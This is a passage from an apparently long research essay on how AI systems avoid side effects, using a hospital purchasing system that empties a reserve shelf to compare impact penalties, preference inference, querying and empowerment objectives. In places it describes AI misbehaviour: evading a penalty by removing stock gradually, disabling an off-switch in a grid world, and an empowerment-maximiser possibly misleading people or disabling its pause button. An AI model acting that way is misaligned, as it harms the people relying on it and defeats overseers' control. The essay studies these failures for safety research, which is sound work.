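| Train that needs a battery, specified | Yes | If weak | If weak | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery, unspecified | No | No | No | Yes |
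| Vase that Alice never went near | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The battery worlds are the closest to a reserve. The train stops after ten steps unless the robot gives it a spare battery, and nobody replaces the batteries. Both penalties count using the battery as a side effect, so when Alice forgets to mention the train, the robot lets it stop. RLSP lets the robot use the spare for its purpose, but it also infers that Alice doesn't want batteries. She started with two and now has one, and wanting to get rid of batteries would explain this almost as well as wanting to run the train. A purchasing system that was installed the morning after a failed delivery could make the same mistake. It would find 10 units where there had been 40 and might infer that the staff prefer to keep less stock.

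### Slack that nobody worked for

The last row of the table shows the main limit. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so she would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it. RLSP therefore gives the vase a weight near zero and the robot walks through it, while both penalties protect it.

Suppose the ward's 40 units came from a duplicated order years ago and never expire. Nobody has to do anything to keep them, so the same stock would be on the shelf whether the buyer values the units or has forgotten them. The probability ratio is 1 instead of 8, yet the units would keep the ward open just as well. Similarly, engineers built a power grid's generators to produce electricity, and the grid's inertia was a side effect. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people need but did not put there.

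Uncertainty about the past helps a little. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered some pasts in which her shortest route led through the vase, and it left the vase alone. Similarly, a buyer who wanted the space could have thrown the 40 units away. Their presence is some evidence that nobody minded them, but hardly evidence that anybody needs them.

Neglect can also lead the method to infer the wrong preferences. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method from grids to simulated robots by training models that simulate events backwards. In some cases, the extended method reproduced a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single state. They acknowledge that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner would like it to be, because the owner may have been too busy to tidy it. Similarly, a ward that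 let its reserve run down because it was short-staffed would look like one that kept a small reserve by choice.

### Catastrophe as the loss of what people have built up

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the benefits already present in the world to measure how bad an outcome is. Their first reference point is the *baseline value*, V∅, the expected discounted reward if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is a loss but not necessarily a catastrophe, since a robot that breaks one vase also falls below it.

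The second reference point is the *orthogonal value*, V⊥, which is the expected reward when events have nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program among those independent of people's preferences. In Minecraft, a computer game where players build cities from blocks, such a distribution might fill the world with random blocks or only air. Either would destroy any city the players had built, but the orthogonal value is still far better than the worst possible value, which only an agent trying to do harm would aim for.

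Performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

η measures how much of the benefit the agent has undone. In a 48-by-48 grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero. About 4.1 of the baseline comes from the good state people have already reached, and the other 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent whose performance is 3.9 or less has undone at least half of the benefit.

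In the depot example, suppose the hospital's true reward is 1 for each day the ward is open, and the orthogonal value is zero because a random arrangement of rooms and supplies would not be a working ward. With γ at 0.99, emptying the shelf lowers the expected total from 100 to about 91, so η is 0.09. With γ at 0.999, the total falls from 1,000 to about 500, so η is 0.5. By this measure, a patient hospital loses half the ward's value on the day the system empties the shelf, although the ward looks the same as the day before. If the hospital has 50 equally valuable wards and only one loses its reserve, η is only 0.01. If the system empties every ward's reserve, η is 0.5 again.

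The definition can't be used to find a buffer, because calculating η requires the true reward. But Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the existing course of events carries information about what people want, and so deserves respect: people have improved the world, they continue to improve it, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the world they live in. RLSP uses only the first. The third resembles accidental slack, as when staff come to depend on a colleague's free afternoons that nobody planned. Nobody worked to create that slack, so the system has no trace of effort to learn from and has to leave things as they are or ask.

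### Asking which features may change

A system that asked about everything would be useless, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), work out which few questions are worth a person's time. They divide the features of the world into *free* features, which the agent knows it may change, *locked* features, which it knows it may not change, and *unknown* features. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until somebody tells it otherwise. It asks for permission to change particular features, whereas Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent lets its mentor choose the action.

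The agent first discards questions whose answers couldn't matter. It works out the best plan for each combination of possible answers, and a feature is *relevant* only if at least one of these plans would change it. In one example, a robot that has to turn off a switch might dirty a carpet, move either of two boxes or open a door on the way, so it considers asking about those. It never asks about a third box, because no good route disturbs it.

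If the agent may ask about only k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

regret(q) = max over q′ and F of [u(q′, F) − u(q, F)]

Here F is the set of features that people would in fact allow the agent to change, q′ is any other question about k features, and u(q, F) is the value of the best plan available to the agent after it asks q and hears the answer. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) had already used minimax regret to focus questions on the most important parts of an unknown reward.

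Suppose the purchasing system could save $10 a day by emptying the shelf, $4 by moving the delivery hour and $3 by switching brands, and may ask one question. It asks about the shelf, because its worst-case regret is then $4, if the shelf is locked and the delivery hour was free. Asking about either of the others could leave it with a regret of $10, if the shelf was free.

This is an advantage for protecting slack. A quantilizer is most likely to use up the buffers whose removal saves the most money, whereas this agent asks about those buffers first because the saving is large. It also keeps the reserve locked while it waits, so the slack is protected even if no answer comes.

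In 1,500 simulated trials with ten carpets whose status was unknown, the algorithm always found the best question where an exhaustive search could confirm it, and took much less time than that search. A simpler, greedy method often did as well when the agent could ask about very few features or nearly all of them, but it fell further behind for numbers in between, such as four of ten relevant features.

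Zhang and colleagues also consider *revertible* features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end of the task. This works well for a door but badly for a reserve, because a shelf that is empty from Monday to Friday gives no protection on Wednesday, even if it is refilled by the weekend.

Locking every unknown feature can leave the agent with no way to do its job. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the agent ask one question at a time until it finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists. Their method assumes that the agent already has a list of features and that the person answering understands them. The agent will neither lock nor ask about a buffer that is missing from the list, such as the nurse's free Tuesday afternoons.

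### Revising the objective as the system runs

People can also correct the objective after the system has started. In the interactive version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the robot a new proxy objective or switches it off.

Their first result is that if nothing is known about how the robot raises its proxy, a human who wants the best guaranteed outcome should switch the robot off at once and gain nothing. The robot might increase a mentioned attribute by a tiny amount ε while lowering an unmentioned one by 1/ε. This raises the proxy, as instructed, but for small enough ε the human is worse off however briefly the robot runs.

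The result changes if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it makes no larger changes than its proxy gain requires. It may still cut an unmentioned attribute, but only to free resources for a mentioned one. The human then needs to know each attribute's *sensitivity*:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from spending one more unit of resource on it. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and values them as though the others kept their present levels, then there is a region around the current state where every gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. The robot is guaranteed to improve true utility as long as its top speed multiplied by the time between reviews is less than the size of this region.

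In the content recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). When revenue and engagement are at 1 and diversity and well-being are at 7, the first two have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two about 0.07, so revenue and engagement belong in the proxy. All four sensitivities are equal when every attribute reaches 5, where true utility also peaks. A human who reviews often enough can stop the robot there.

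A ward's reserve is harder to manage this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility changes smoothly, but the value of a buffer can drop suddenly. If the ward uses exactly 30 units a day and any shortage closes it, removing the units above 30 does no harm, but removing one more closes the ward. A system that removed one unit a week would give weekly reviewers ten chances to intervene before the shelf fell below 30, but the depot's system can clear the shelf before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the human knows the sensitivities, and leave the limits of human rationality to later work.

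### When people do not know what they rely on

Those limits are the main difficulty with both asking and revising. A manager who joined the hospital two years ago has a 48% chance of never having seen a delivery fail (0.999⁷³⁰). If the system asked a manager who had never seen a failure whether the ward uses the 40 units, the manager would truthfully say no, and the system would then have permission. Krakovna and colleagues question more generally how well an agent could learn from human oversight which side effects to avoid.

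The best reply is that people can recognise a need they would never have thought to list, if the question describes what would be lost. "May I clear this shelf?" is likely to get a yes, so the purchasing system could ask whether the ward could manage without a delivery for one morning. The manager can answer that without having seen a failure. The system can also ask whoever placed the refill orders, since that person probably had a reason. Shah and colleagues suggest combining inference with questions in a similar way. Their robot would tell Alice when her instructions conflict with the preferences it has inferred, then ask her what she wants.

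This reply needs a system that can imagine a failed delivery, but a system trained on the same two years of records has the same 48% chance of finding none in them. If the reserve also exists by accident, the order book shows no refills either. Protecting the shelf then depends on both the rule of leaving unknown features alone and a manager who says "I don't know" instead of "go ahead".

### Whether current agents ask

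Agents built on language models can inspect their surroundings and ask questions in ordinary language, so they could both infer slack and ask about it. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether 16 models would discover requirements that the user had left out. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and a careful agent would first check which files have backups. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. That figure understates ordinary performance, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

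*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studies when agents ask before they act. Each of its 156 scenarios gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs of scenarios, only one feature is meant to differ. For example, a user asks the model to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a file to the trash or to delete it permanently.

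Ten models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user had not requested it, the share of trials in which the models went ahead fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered that share by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, although about half of the pairs used to test these two features also changed something else. Three computer-science students provided human judgments for comparison. Where most of them would not have acted, the models still acted in 20% to 59% of trials.

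Emptying the ward's shelf would trigger few of these warnings. The hospital asked for lower storage costs, so the action falls within the request. It also looks reversible, since the system can refill the shelf within a day. An agent that judges by these features would see it as similar to moving a file to the trash.

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the task version never mentioned permission.

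Written rules worked much better. Three of the models were tested on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask, and they were right 97% to 100% of the time. A hospital could therefore tell its purchasing system to ask before lowering the usual level of any stock. Whoever wrote that rule wouldn't need to know what each shelf was for, but someone would still have to answer correctly when the system asked.

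## Would these penalties notice a buffer disappearing?

Unlike a system that asks before it acts, an impact penalty doesn't need somebody who knows the answer. But it keeps the 40 units on the shelf only if the loss it measures exceeds the saving on storage. The depot example is simple enough that we can calculate that loss.

The calculations below use a discount factor of 0.996 a day, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the purchasing system acts once a day, after the morning delivery, and anything it orders for the reserve arrives by evening. If it clears the shelf today and reorders tomorrow, the ward faces exactly one morning without a reserve.

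### The penalty for clearing the shelf

In relative reachability, the state "ward open, shelf full" has a reachability of 1 before the system clears the shelf. Afterwards that state is a day away, which multiplies its reachability by 0.996. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that tomorrow's delivery fails and the ward closes first, which multiplies it by 0.999. The result is about 0.995, a drop of 0.005. When an agent breaks a vase, the reachability of the state with the vase whole drops from 1 to 0, so by this measure a broken vase is 200 times as serious as an empty shelf.

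Even 0.005 is somewhat high. Relative reachability averages over all states, and many of them take several days to reach anyway. The system could refill the shelf on the way to those states, so their reachability falls only by the 0.1% chance that the ward closes.

For AUP, suppose the only auxiliary goal is "ward supplied", which pays 1 for each day the ward is open. With a full shelf, the best policy for this goal earns 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the system clears the shelf first, the best policy earns

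1 + 0.996 × 0.999 × 250 ≈ 249.75

The difference is 0.25, and dividing by the scale of 250 gives a penalty of 0.001. Closing the ward entirely would give a penalty of almost 1.

The penalty is small because AUP uses the value of the best policy for the auxiliary goal, and the best way to keep the ward supplied is to refill the shelf at the first opportunity. The purchasing system has no intention of doing that, since its reward is for low storage costs. If the shelf stays empty, the expected total is

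1/(1 − 0.996 × 0.999) ≈ 200

so the ward really loses 50 out of 250, or 20%. AUP registers a loss of 0.1%.

Both measures penalize losing the ability to restore something. This works for a vase, because a broken vase is bad precisely when nobody can mend it. Lost slack can usually still be restored, and the harm comes from nobody restoring it. The penalty is smallest for the buffers that are easiest to refill. If the supply took ten days to replace, the AUP penalty would be about ten times as high, but each morning with an empty shelf would be no more dangerous.

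Relative reachability also leaves out a reason the refill might never happen. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it counts the time needed to reach a state but not the reward given up on the way. The purchasing system could refill the shelf in one day, but keeping it full would reduce its reward every day after that.

### What the baseline does with an empty shelf

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the system is penalized only on the day it clears the shelf. The next day, the shelf is empty in the baseline too, so the penalty is zero. The system therefore compares a single penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 with a saving that continues every day, which at this discount factor is worth 250 days' savings. When a delivery eventually fails, the ward closes in the baseline as well, so the closure adds no penalty.

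The inaction baseline compares each day with a world in which the system never touched the shelf. Under relative reachability, the loss for the state "ward open, shelf full" is 0.005 on each day that the shelf is empty and the ward is still open. Once the ward has closed, the loss is 1 a day, because the ward stayed open through the failed delivery only in the baseline. A system that plans ahead takes these later penalties into account before it clears the shelf. Their expected discounted total is about 51, compared with 250 for a vase that stays broken. The penalty for emptying the shelf is now about a fifth of the penalty for breaking the vase instead of a two-hundredth, which matches the 20% that the ward loses.

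The inaction baseline also gives the system a reason to refill the shelf, since refilling it stops the daily penalty. But the same baseline encourages harmful offsetting. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) try to distinguish harmful offsetting from useful offsetting. Offsetting is good when it reverses something the agent did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, and bad when it reverses a consequence of reaching the goal, such as a rescued vase staying intact. They suggest using a causal graph to find the states that follow from reaching the goal, then preventing the agent from interfering with them.

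This distinction is hard to apply to the depot. The purchasing system receives reward each day and its task never ends, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to treat such tasks. The empty shelf is also both the means of saving money and the result. Rewarding the agent for a finished state, an earlier suggestion for preventing harmful offsetting, doesn't help either, because the empty shelf is already the state that earns the purchasing system its reward.

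### When doing nothing closes the ward

Lindner and colleagues warn that inaction isn't a safe baseline for a system that has to keep acting, and a purchasing system is one. If doing nothing means placing no orders, the orders already placed keep the trucks coming for a few more days. Then the reserve covers one morning, and the ward closes the next. If the reserve shelf is already empty, the ward closes one day earlier. In a rollout that compares the two futures on day nine, the ward is closed in both, so the penalty for clearing the shelf is zero.

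The designer can avoid this by defining inaction as "keep placing the ordinary daily orders". But a reserve can also disappear without the system removing anything. When a delivery fails, the ward takes 30 units and leaves 10 on the shelf. If the ordinary orders don't include refills, the shelf stays at 10 in both baselines, so the system receives no penalty for leaving it there, and the next failed delivery closes the ward. Many buffers probably disappear this way, because they are used or expire and nobody replaces them. A penalty on change protects them only if the baseline includes their upkeep.

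Lindner and colleagues note that experts could design a safe baseline policy by hand, but that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human as a reference value. Kosoy's value is for judging performance, but a similar policy could serve as the baseline for an impact penalty. "Doing nothing" would then mean that the hospital's buyers do the ordering. This would cover refills without anyone having to list them, as long as the buyers still make them.

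### How far ahead the rollout looks

Rollouts are meant to capture delayed effects, and they do make the penalty larger. Suppose that doing nothing means placing the ordinary orders, and that after clearing the shelf the system does nothing until day nine. By then the ward has gone nine mornings without a reserve, and the chance that it has closed is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.9%. If the rollout lasts 1,000 days, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

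| How AUP compares the two futures | Penalty for clearing the shelf |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.001 |
| On day 9 | 0.009 |
| On day 1,000 | 0.63 |
| On every later day, with discounted weights | 0.20 |

Turner and colleagues used nine-step rollouts and found that the exact length didn't affect their results if rollouts were long enough for the relevant events to happen. Their test worlds lasted at most 20 steps. In the depot, the relevant event takes 1,000 days on average to happen, and a designer who doesn't know about the reserve has no reason to choose a rollout that long. The last row uses Krakovna and colleagues' weighting, which removes the need to choose a length. With a discount factor of 0.996, it recovers the ward's true loss of 20%.

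A long rollout also has a drawback. AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so with a 1,000-day rollout, refilling a shelf that was already empty when the system arrived brings a penalty of about 0.63. The penalty then discourages refilling an empty shelf as strongly as it discourages emptying a full one.

Rollouts also exaggerate the effect of temporary changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing after its current action can jump but can't plan its landing. In the same way, a system that takes old stock off the shelf to replace it with fresh stock tomorrow is penalized as if it would never replace it. They suggest replacing the simulated inaction with something else, such as the agent's current policy. This suits slack well. Rotating the stock would bring a penalty of about 0.001, because the policy puts fresh units on the shelf the next day, while clearing it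 for good would bring the full 0.20.

The other branch of the comparison should still use inaction, which Lindner and colleagues consider the logical choice for the baseline. If both branches followed the system's own policy, the system in the baseline would clear the shelf tomorrow instead of today. The two futures would then differ by only one morning, and the penalty would return to 0.001.

### What the model has to contain

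Every figure above assumes that the system's model includes failed deliveries. If the system's records contain none and its model treats deliveries as certain, an empty shelf never closes the ward in that model. The AUP penalty is then zero for any rollout length, and the relative reachability penalty is only the 0.004 that comes from a day's delay. Underestimating the failure rate also lowers the AUP penalty, which falls from 0.63 to 0.095 with a 1,000-day rollout if the model puts failures at 1 in 10,000.

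At least one auxiliary goal must also depend on the ward. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default. If only one of 30 equally valuable goals depends on the ward, and clearing the shelf leaves the other 29 unchanged, the scaled penalty falls from 0.20 to less than 0.007.

A designer could choose more relevant goals, but that requires some idea of what matters. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. A penalty on the number of units moved would likewise treat the ward's reserve like 40 boxes of spare envelopes. Value functions such as those in AUP can assign the two different values, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can misspecify value functions just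 as they misspecify rewards.

The hospital's designer has to include failed deliveries in the model and a supplied ward among the goals, much as a grid operator writing a contingency list has to name the loss of a line and state what must keep working afterwards. For a penalty, the designer also has to give the probability of the failure, which a constraint does not require. Even then, the system may accept the penalty if the saving is large enough.

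The penalty's one advantage over the list is that someone has to specify only the possible failures, not every buffer that protects against them. A rule that requires 30 units on the shelf doesn't cover the backup refrigerator that keeps them usable. If the model includes power cuts and their effect on the supply, the single goal "ward supplied" gives the system a reason to keep the refrigerator too.

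Adding detail to the model can make a penalty less useful. In a world that is sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a different future. An extra order changes a truck's route, which changes the traffic. Lindner and colleagues argue that a penalty will then either stop the agent from acting at all or, if the designer weakens it, let real side effects through. A coarser description of the world might reduce this noise, but one that ignores individual trucks could easily ignore individual shelves too.

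They see more promise in Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. Chance events unrelated to the agent then average out. The empty shelf would stand out because the probability that the ward is open on day 1,000 falls from nearly 1 to 0.37, while a rerouted truck changes hardly any such probability. There would also be no need to match the same failed delivery in two simulated worlds. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that had put the idea into practice.

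### Emptying the shelf one unit at a time

A system might try to avoid the penalty by removing one unit a day, so that each change is too small to matter. Whether this works depends on how the penalty turns changes in value into a number. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP in a common form:

d = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

Here x is a state or an auxiliary goal, Vₓ is how well the agent can reach or pursue it, wₓ is a weight, and f converts each difference into a penalty (AUP takes the absolute value). A designer might prefer an f that squares the differences or ignores small ones, so that harmless everyday actions don't add up to a large penalty.

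Suppose that clearing the shelf does 0.20 in damage, 0.005 for each of its 40 units, and that the baseline is stepwise.

| Form of f | All 40 units at once | One unit a day |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Squared change | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Absolute change, ignoring anything below 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |

With absolute changes, the system gains nothing by going slowly, because the small steps always add up to at least the whole change. Discounting lowers the total penalty by about 7% over the 40 days, but going slowly also delays the savings. With squared changes, splitting the removal into n equal steps divides the penalty by n. With a threshold, the system can remove the whole reserve in small steps without any penalty.

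The equal shares matter because, if the ward uses exactly 30 units a day, removing the eleventh unit does all the damage in one step. No schedule can split that step, so the full penalty applies under all three forms. Gradual removal is more dangerous for buffers that lose their value little by little, such as a reserve against varying demand or the free time in a team's week.

The inaction baseline closes this loophole because it compares today's shelf with the original one. By the fortieth day, the measured change is the full 0.20, however slowly the system made it.

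### Whose ability counts

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that AUP and relative reachability take the agent's perspective and don't measure what people can do. After clearing the shelf, the purchasing system can refill it in a day, but the nurses might not notice it is empty until a monthly stock check. If they had to order the refill themselves, the ward would go about 30 mornings without a reserve. Its chance of closing in that time would be about 3%, or 30 times what AUP measures.

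Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build other people's prospects into the agent's reward. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an extra

γ · α · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that somebody else in the environment might have, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much other people's prospects count. A second coefficient, on the agent's own reward, is 1 here. The others follow fixed policies, which need not be optimal. One variant uses the lowest V instead of the average, so that the agent looks after whoever would be worst off. Another replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then gets no credit for making people better off than they were at the start, but gets less reward if they end up worse off.

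Their experiments include a shared resource that is easy to put back. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. An agent that ignores the other leaves with the key. It loses no ability by keeping it, but the other agent can't finish its task.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 |
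| Above 1 | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key, and the second gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. If the coefficient exceeds 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first.

In the depot, the value function could belong to ward staff who cannot reorder the supply. Its value is 250 with a full shelf and 200 with an empty one, which gives the true loss of 20%. No rollout is needed because the value function already reflects what happens when nobody refills the shelf. But the purchasing system never finishes, so it would need another version of the method, in which the agent receives a share of other people's rewards as they occur. If one of those rewards is for keeping the ward open, the designer has nearly written the ward into the objective. Alamdari and colleagues did not try to solve the problem of how to obtain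 a realistic set of value functions, and they note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid guessing what people actually want. They measure a person's power as

W = log₂ Σ P(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over a wide range of goals g that the person might have, and P(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g. The AI's objective combines the power of everyone affected, now and later, and gives extra weight to those with the least.

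Two features make this measure suited to detecting lost slack. First, P(g) depends on what the AI will actually do, not on the best it could do for that goal, so a purchasing system gets no credit for being able to refill the shelf if it won't. Second, ζ is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and reliability is most of what a buffer provides. When ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes adds 2 to the sum, while a choice between two coin tosses adds only 1. Suppose a nurse's goal is to treat a patient on the ward 1,000 days from now. Leaving the shelf empty lowers the probability from about 1 to 0.37, and the goal's contribution from 1 to about 0.14. A measure that only counted available options could miss this loss.

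This is an objective for the AI to pursue, and it brings risks that an ordinary penalty doesn't. Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI might sometimes mislead people about how others will behave, or disable its own pause button if it considered its help important enough. They also advise against fully maximising the measure, because it probably omits some aspects of power, and strong optimisation could drive those to very undesirable levels.

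The designer still has to decide whose power to include. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in small grid worlds to increase one user's influence over future events. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, a bystander ended up with less influence. In one of their examples, an AI books scarce meeting rooms and the best time slots for a manager, leaving the rest of the team less able to arrange their own work. A reachability measure might not detect the loss, since the same states can remain possible while the bystander no longer has any say in them. A purchasing system that protected only the power of the hospital's buyers could reduce the ward's influence in the same way.

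Including the ward staff still leaves a gap. If the purchasing system would reliably refill the shelf before every risky morning, the staff's measured power would hardly change, even though they would come to depend on the system instead of the stock. Heitzig and Potham suggest including in the AI's world model a chance that the AI itself stops working at any step. They require this chance to be greater than 1 minus the AI's discount factor, which would be 0.4% a day in the depot. The system would then have a reason to leave people with reserves they can use without it. The designer has to add this contingency by hand, much as a grid operator lists the loss of a generator, and would have to add a failed delivery separately.

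## Telling slack from waste, and how strong the penalty must be

Research on impact penalties began with examples in which the damage is incidental to the task. Breaking a vase doesn't help a robot carry a box, and the robot would avoid the vase if the way around it were just as short. The purchasing system's task, however, is to cut storage costs, which it does by removing idle stock. A penalty strong enough to protect the reserve might therefore stop the system from doing its job.

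Lindner and colleagues split the reward a designer really wants into two parts, one for the task and one for how the system should treat everything else. The task part is easier to write down, and an impact penalty is a rough substitute for the other part. This division works for the box and the vase. In the depot example, however, the same 40 units fall under both parts, because doing the task means reducing stock, while the hospital wants that stock left alone but hasn't said so.

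### Expired goods next to the reserve

Suppose the ward's storeroom holds 40 expired units as well as the 40 in reserve. Both lots cost the same to store, and clearing either is worth 0.05 to the purchasing system, on a scale where finishing the whole task is worth 1. The hospital wants to clear the expired units and keep the reserve.

A penalty that only counts the units removed might be 0.1 for each lot. The system then gains from clearing a lot only if 0.05 is more than 0.1λ, so it clears both lots when λ is below 0.5 and keeps both when λ is above 0.5. No λ gives the hospital what it wants. Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their chemical plant, where a high λ shuts the plant down and a low one risks releasing toxic waste.

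Relative reachability can do worse, because waste is often harder to get back than slack. The system can reorder the reserve in a day, so clearing it lowers reachability by only 0.005. To get the expired goods back, someone would have to buy new units and wait for them to expire. If that takes a year, the reachability of the storeroom's present state falls from 1 to 0.996³⁶⁵, or about 0.23. Counting that state alone, the penalty is 0.77 for throwing out the expired goods and 0.005 for emptying the reserve. The system clears the expired goods only if λ is below about 0.065, but it empties the reserve at any λ below 10, so between those values it keeps the waste and removes the slack.

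AUP can distinguish the expired units from the reserve if its auxiliary goals depend on one and not the other. Expired units contribute nothing to the goal "ward supplied", so clearing them brings no penalty, while clearing the reserve does. But a designer who includes that goal has already told the system something about what the hospital values. Random goals don't help in this way, because a random goal is as likely to favour a room full of expired goods as a room with a reserve.

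The storeroom's records can't distinguish slack from waste either, because neither lot moves on an ordinary day. Even knowing the condition of the goods is not enough. When the reserve is meant to cover one missed delivery, its last 10 units are slack if daily use varies and waste if it doesn't. The shelf looks the same in both cases, so a measure of physical change can't tell them apart.

Lindner and colleagues suggest another use for the penalty that partly avoids this problem. A high penalty could prompt the system to ask the designer for feedback, especially when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. The purchasing system would then ask about both lots, and a manager could approve the first and refuse the second. This suits a measure that is neutral about values, because the manager judges which changes are acceptable. The penalty must still be large enough to notice, and with relative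 reachability the system would be far more likely to ask about the expired goods than about the reserve.

### How large λ has to be

Even without the expired goods, the hospital has to choose λ. If emptying the reserve is worth g and brings a penalty of p before λ multiplies it, the penalty deters the system only when

λ > g/p

With g at 0.05 and p at 0.001, which is the AUP penalty for a comparison one step ahead, λ has to exceed 50.

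Turner and colleagues found that their agents stopped reaching the goal once λ exceeded 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. After that the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal, so every auxiliary Q-value dropped to zero. The penalty therefore equaled the scaling term, and dividing the penalty by that term gave 1. This made the agent's total for reaching the goal 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1. The total was about 0.33 at their default λ of 0.67 and would have been −49 at a λ of 50.

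The next table applies this to the depot, using the penalties from the different ways of comparing the two futures.

| How AUP compares the two futures | Penalty for emptying the shelf | λ needed to deter it | Total for reaching a goal that ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 0.001 | 50 | −49 |
| On day 9 | 0.009 | 5.6 | −4.6 |
| On every later day, with discounted weights | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
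| On day 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The limit of 1 comes partly from how the test worlds end. The purchasing system's work continues, so it may never face the full penalty for finishing. But a λ of 50 would still stop it from doing useful work. Suppose changing to a better supplier brings a penalty of 0.01, because it slightly alters what the system could achieve later. A λ of 50 raises that penalty to 0.5, so the change would have to be worth more than half the entire task. Google DeepMind has criticised quantilizers for holding back harmless work as much as dangerous work, and the same criticism would apply here.

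With a penalty of 0.63, a λ of about 0.08 protects the reserve and hardly affects anything else. The dispute over how strong the penalty should be is therefore largely about what the system models. At the default λ of 0.67, the reserve is safe if the rollout looks at least 78 days ahead and includes failed deliveries.

In a closely parallel case from one of the grid worlds, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch. The versions of AUP that measured too small a penalty for this left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, which was too high for them to reach the goal in any of the worlds. The full version, with nine-step rollouts and the stepwise baseline, left the switch alone at λ = 0.67, so better measurement protected the switch without a penalty so strong that the agent could not reach any goal.

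None of these values of λ means much without the scale of the task reward. Turner and colleagues show that if the designer multiplies the task reward by some number, λ must be multiplied by the same number to keep behaviour unchanged. A hospital that measured savings in cents instead of dollars would need a λ 100 times as large.

### Raising the permitted impact step by step

Designers rarely know g or p in advance, so they tune λ. The natural method is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues object that, with fixed-size steps, the designer might jump from a λ that causes inaction straight to one that permits harm. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the useful range can be very small.

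Alexander Turner, who led the work on AUP and posts online as TurnTrout, later worked out when the gradual method is safe. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, has the agent choose the plan that maximises

utility − impact/R

where R is the permitted level of impact and plays the role of 1/λ. As R grows, the agent becomes willing to accept plans with more impact. A plan with more utility and more impact overtakes another when

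R > (difference in impact)/(difference in utility)

The post illustrates this with two jobs, where dollars are the utility and hours are the impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but compared with the lawn it adds only $25 for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour. Someone who values an hour at between $8.33 and $20 should therefore mow the lawn, and only someone who values it at less than $8.33 should take the route. The value of an hour corresponds to λ, so as λ falls, the best choice changes from neither job to the lawn, and then to the route.

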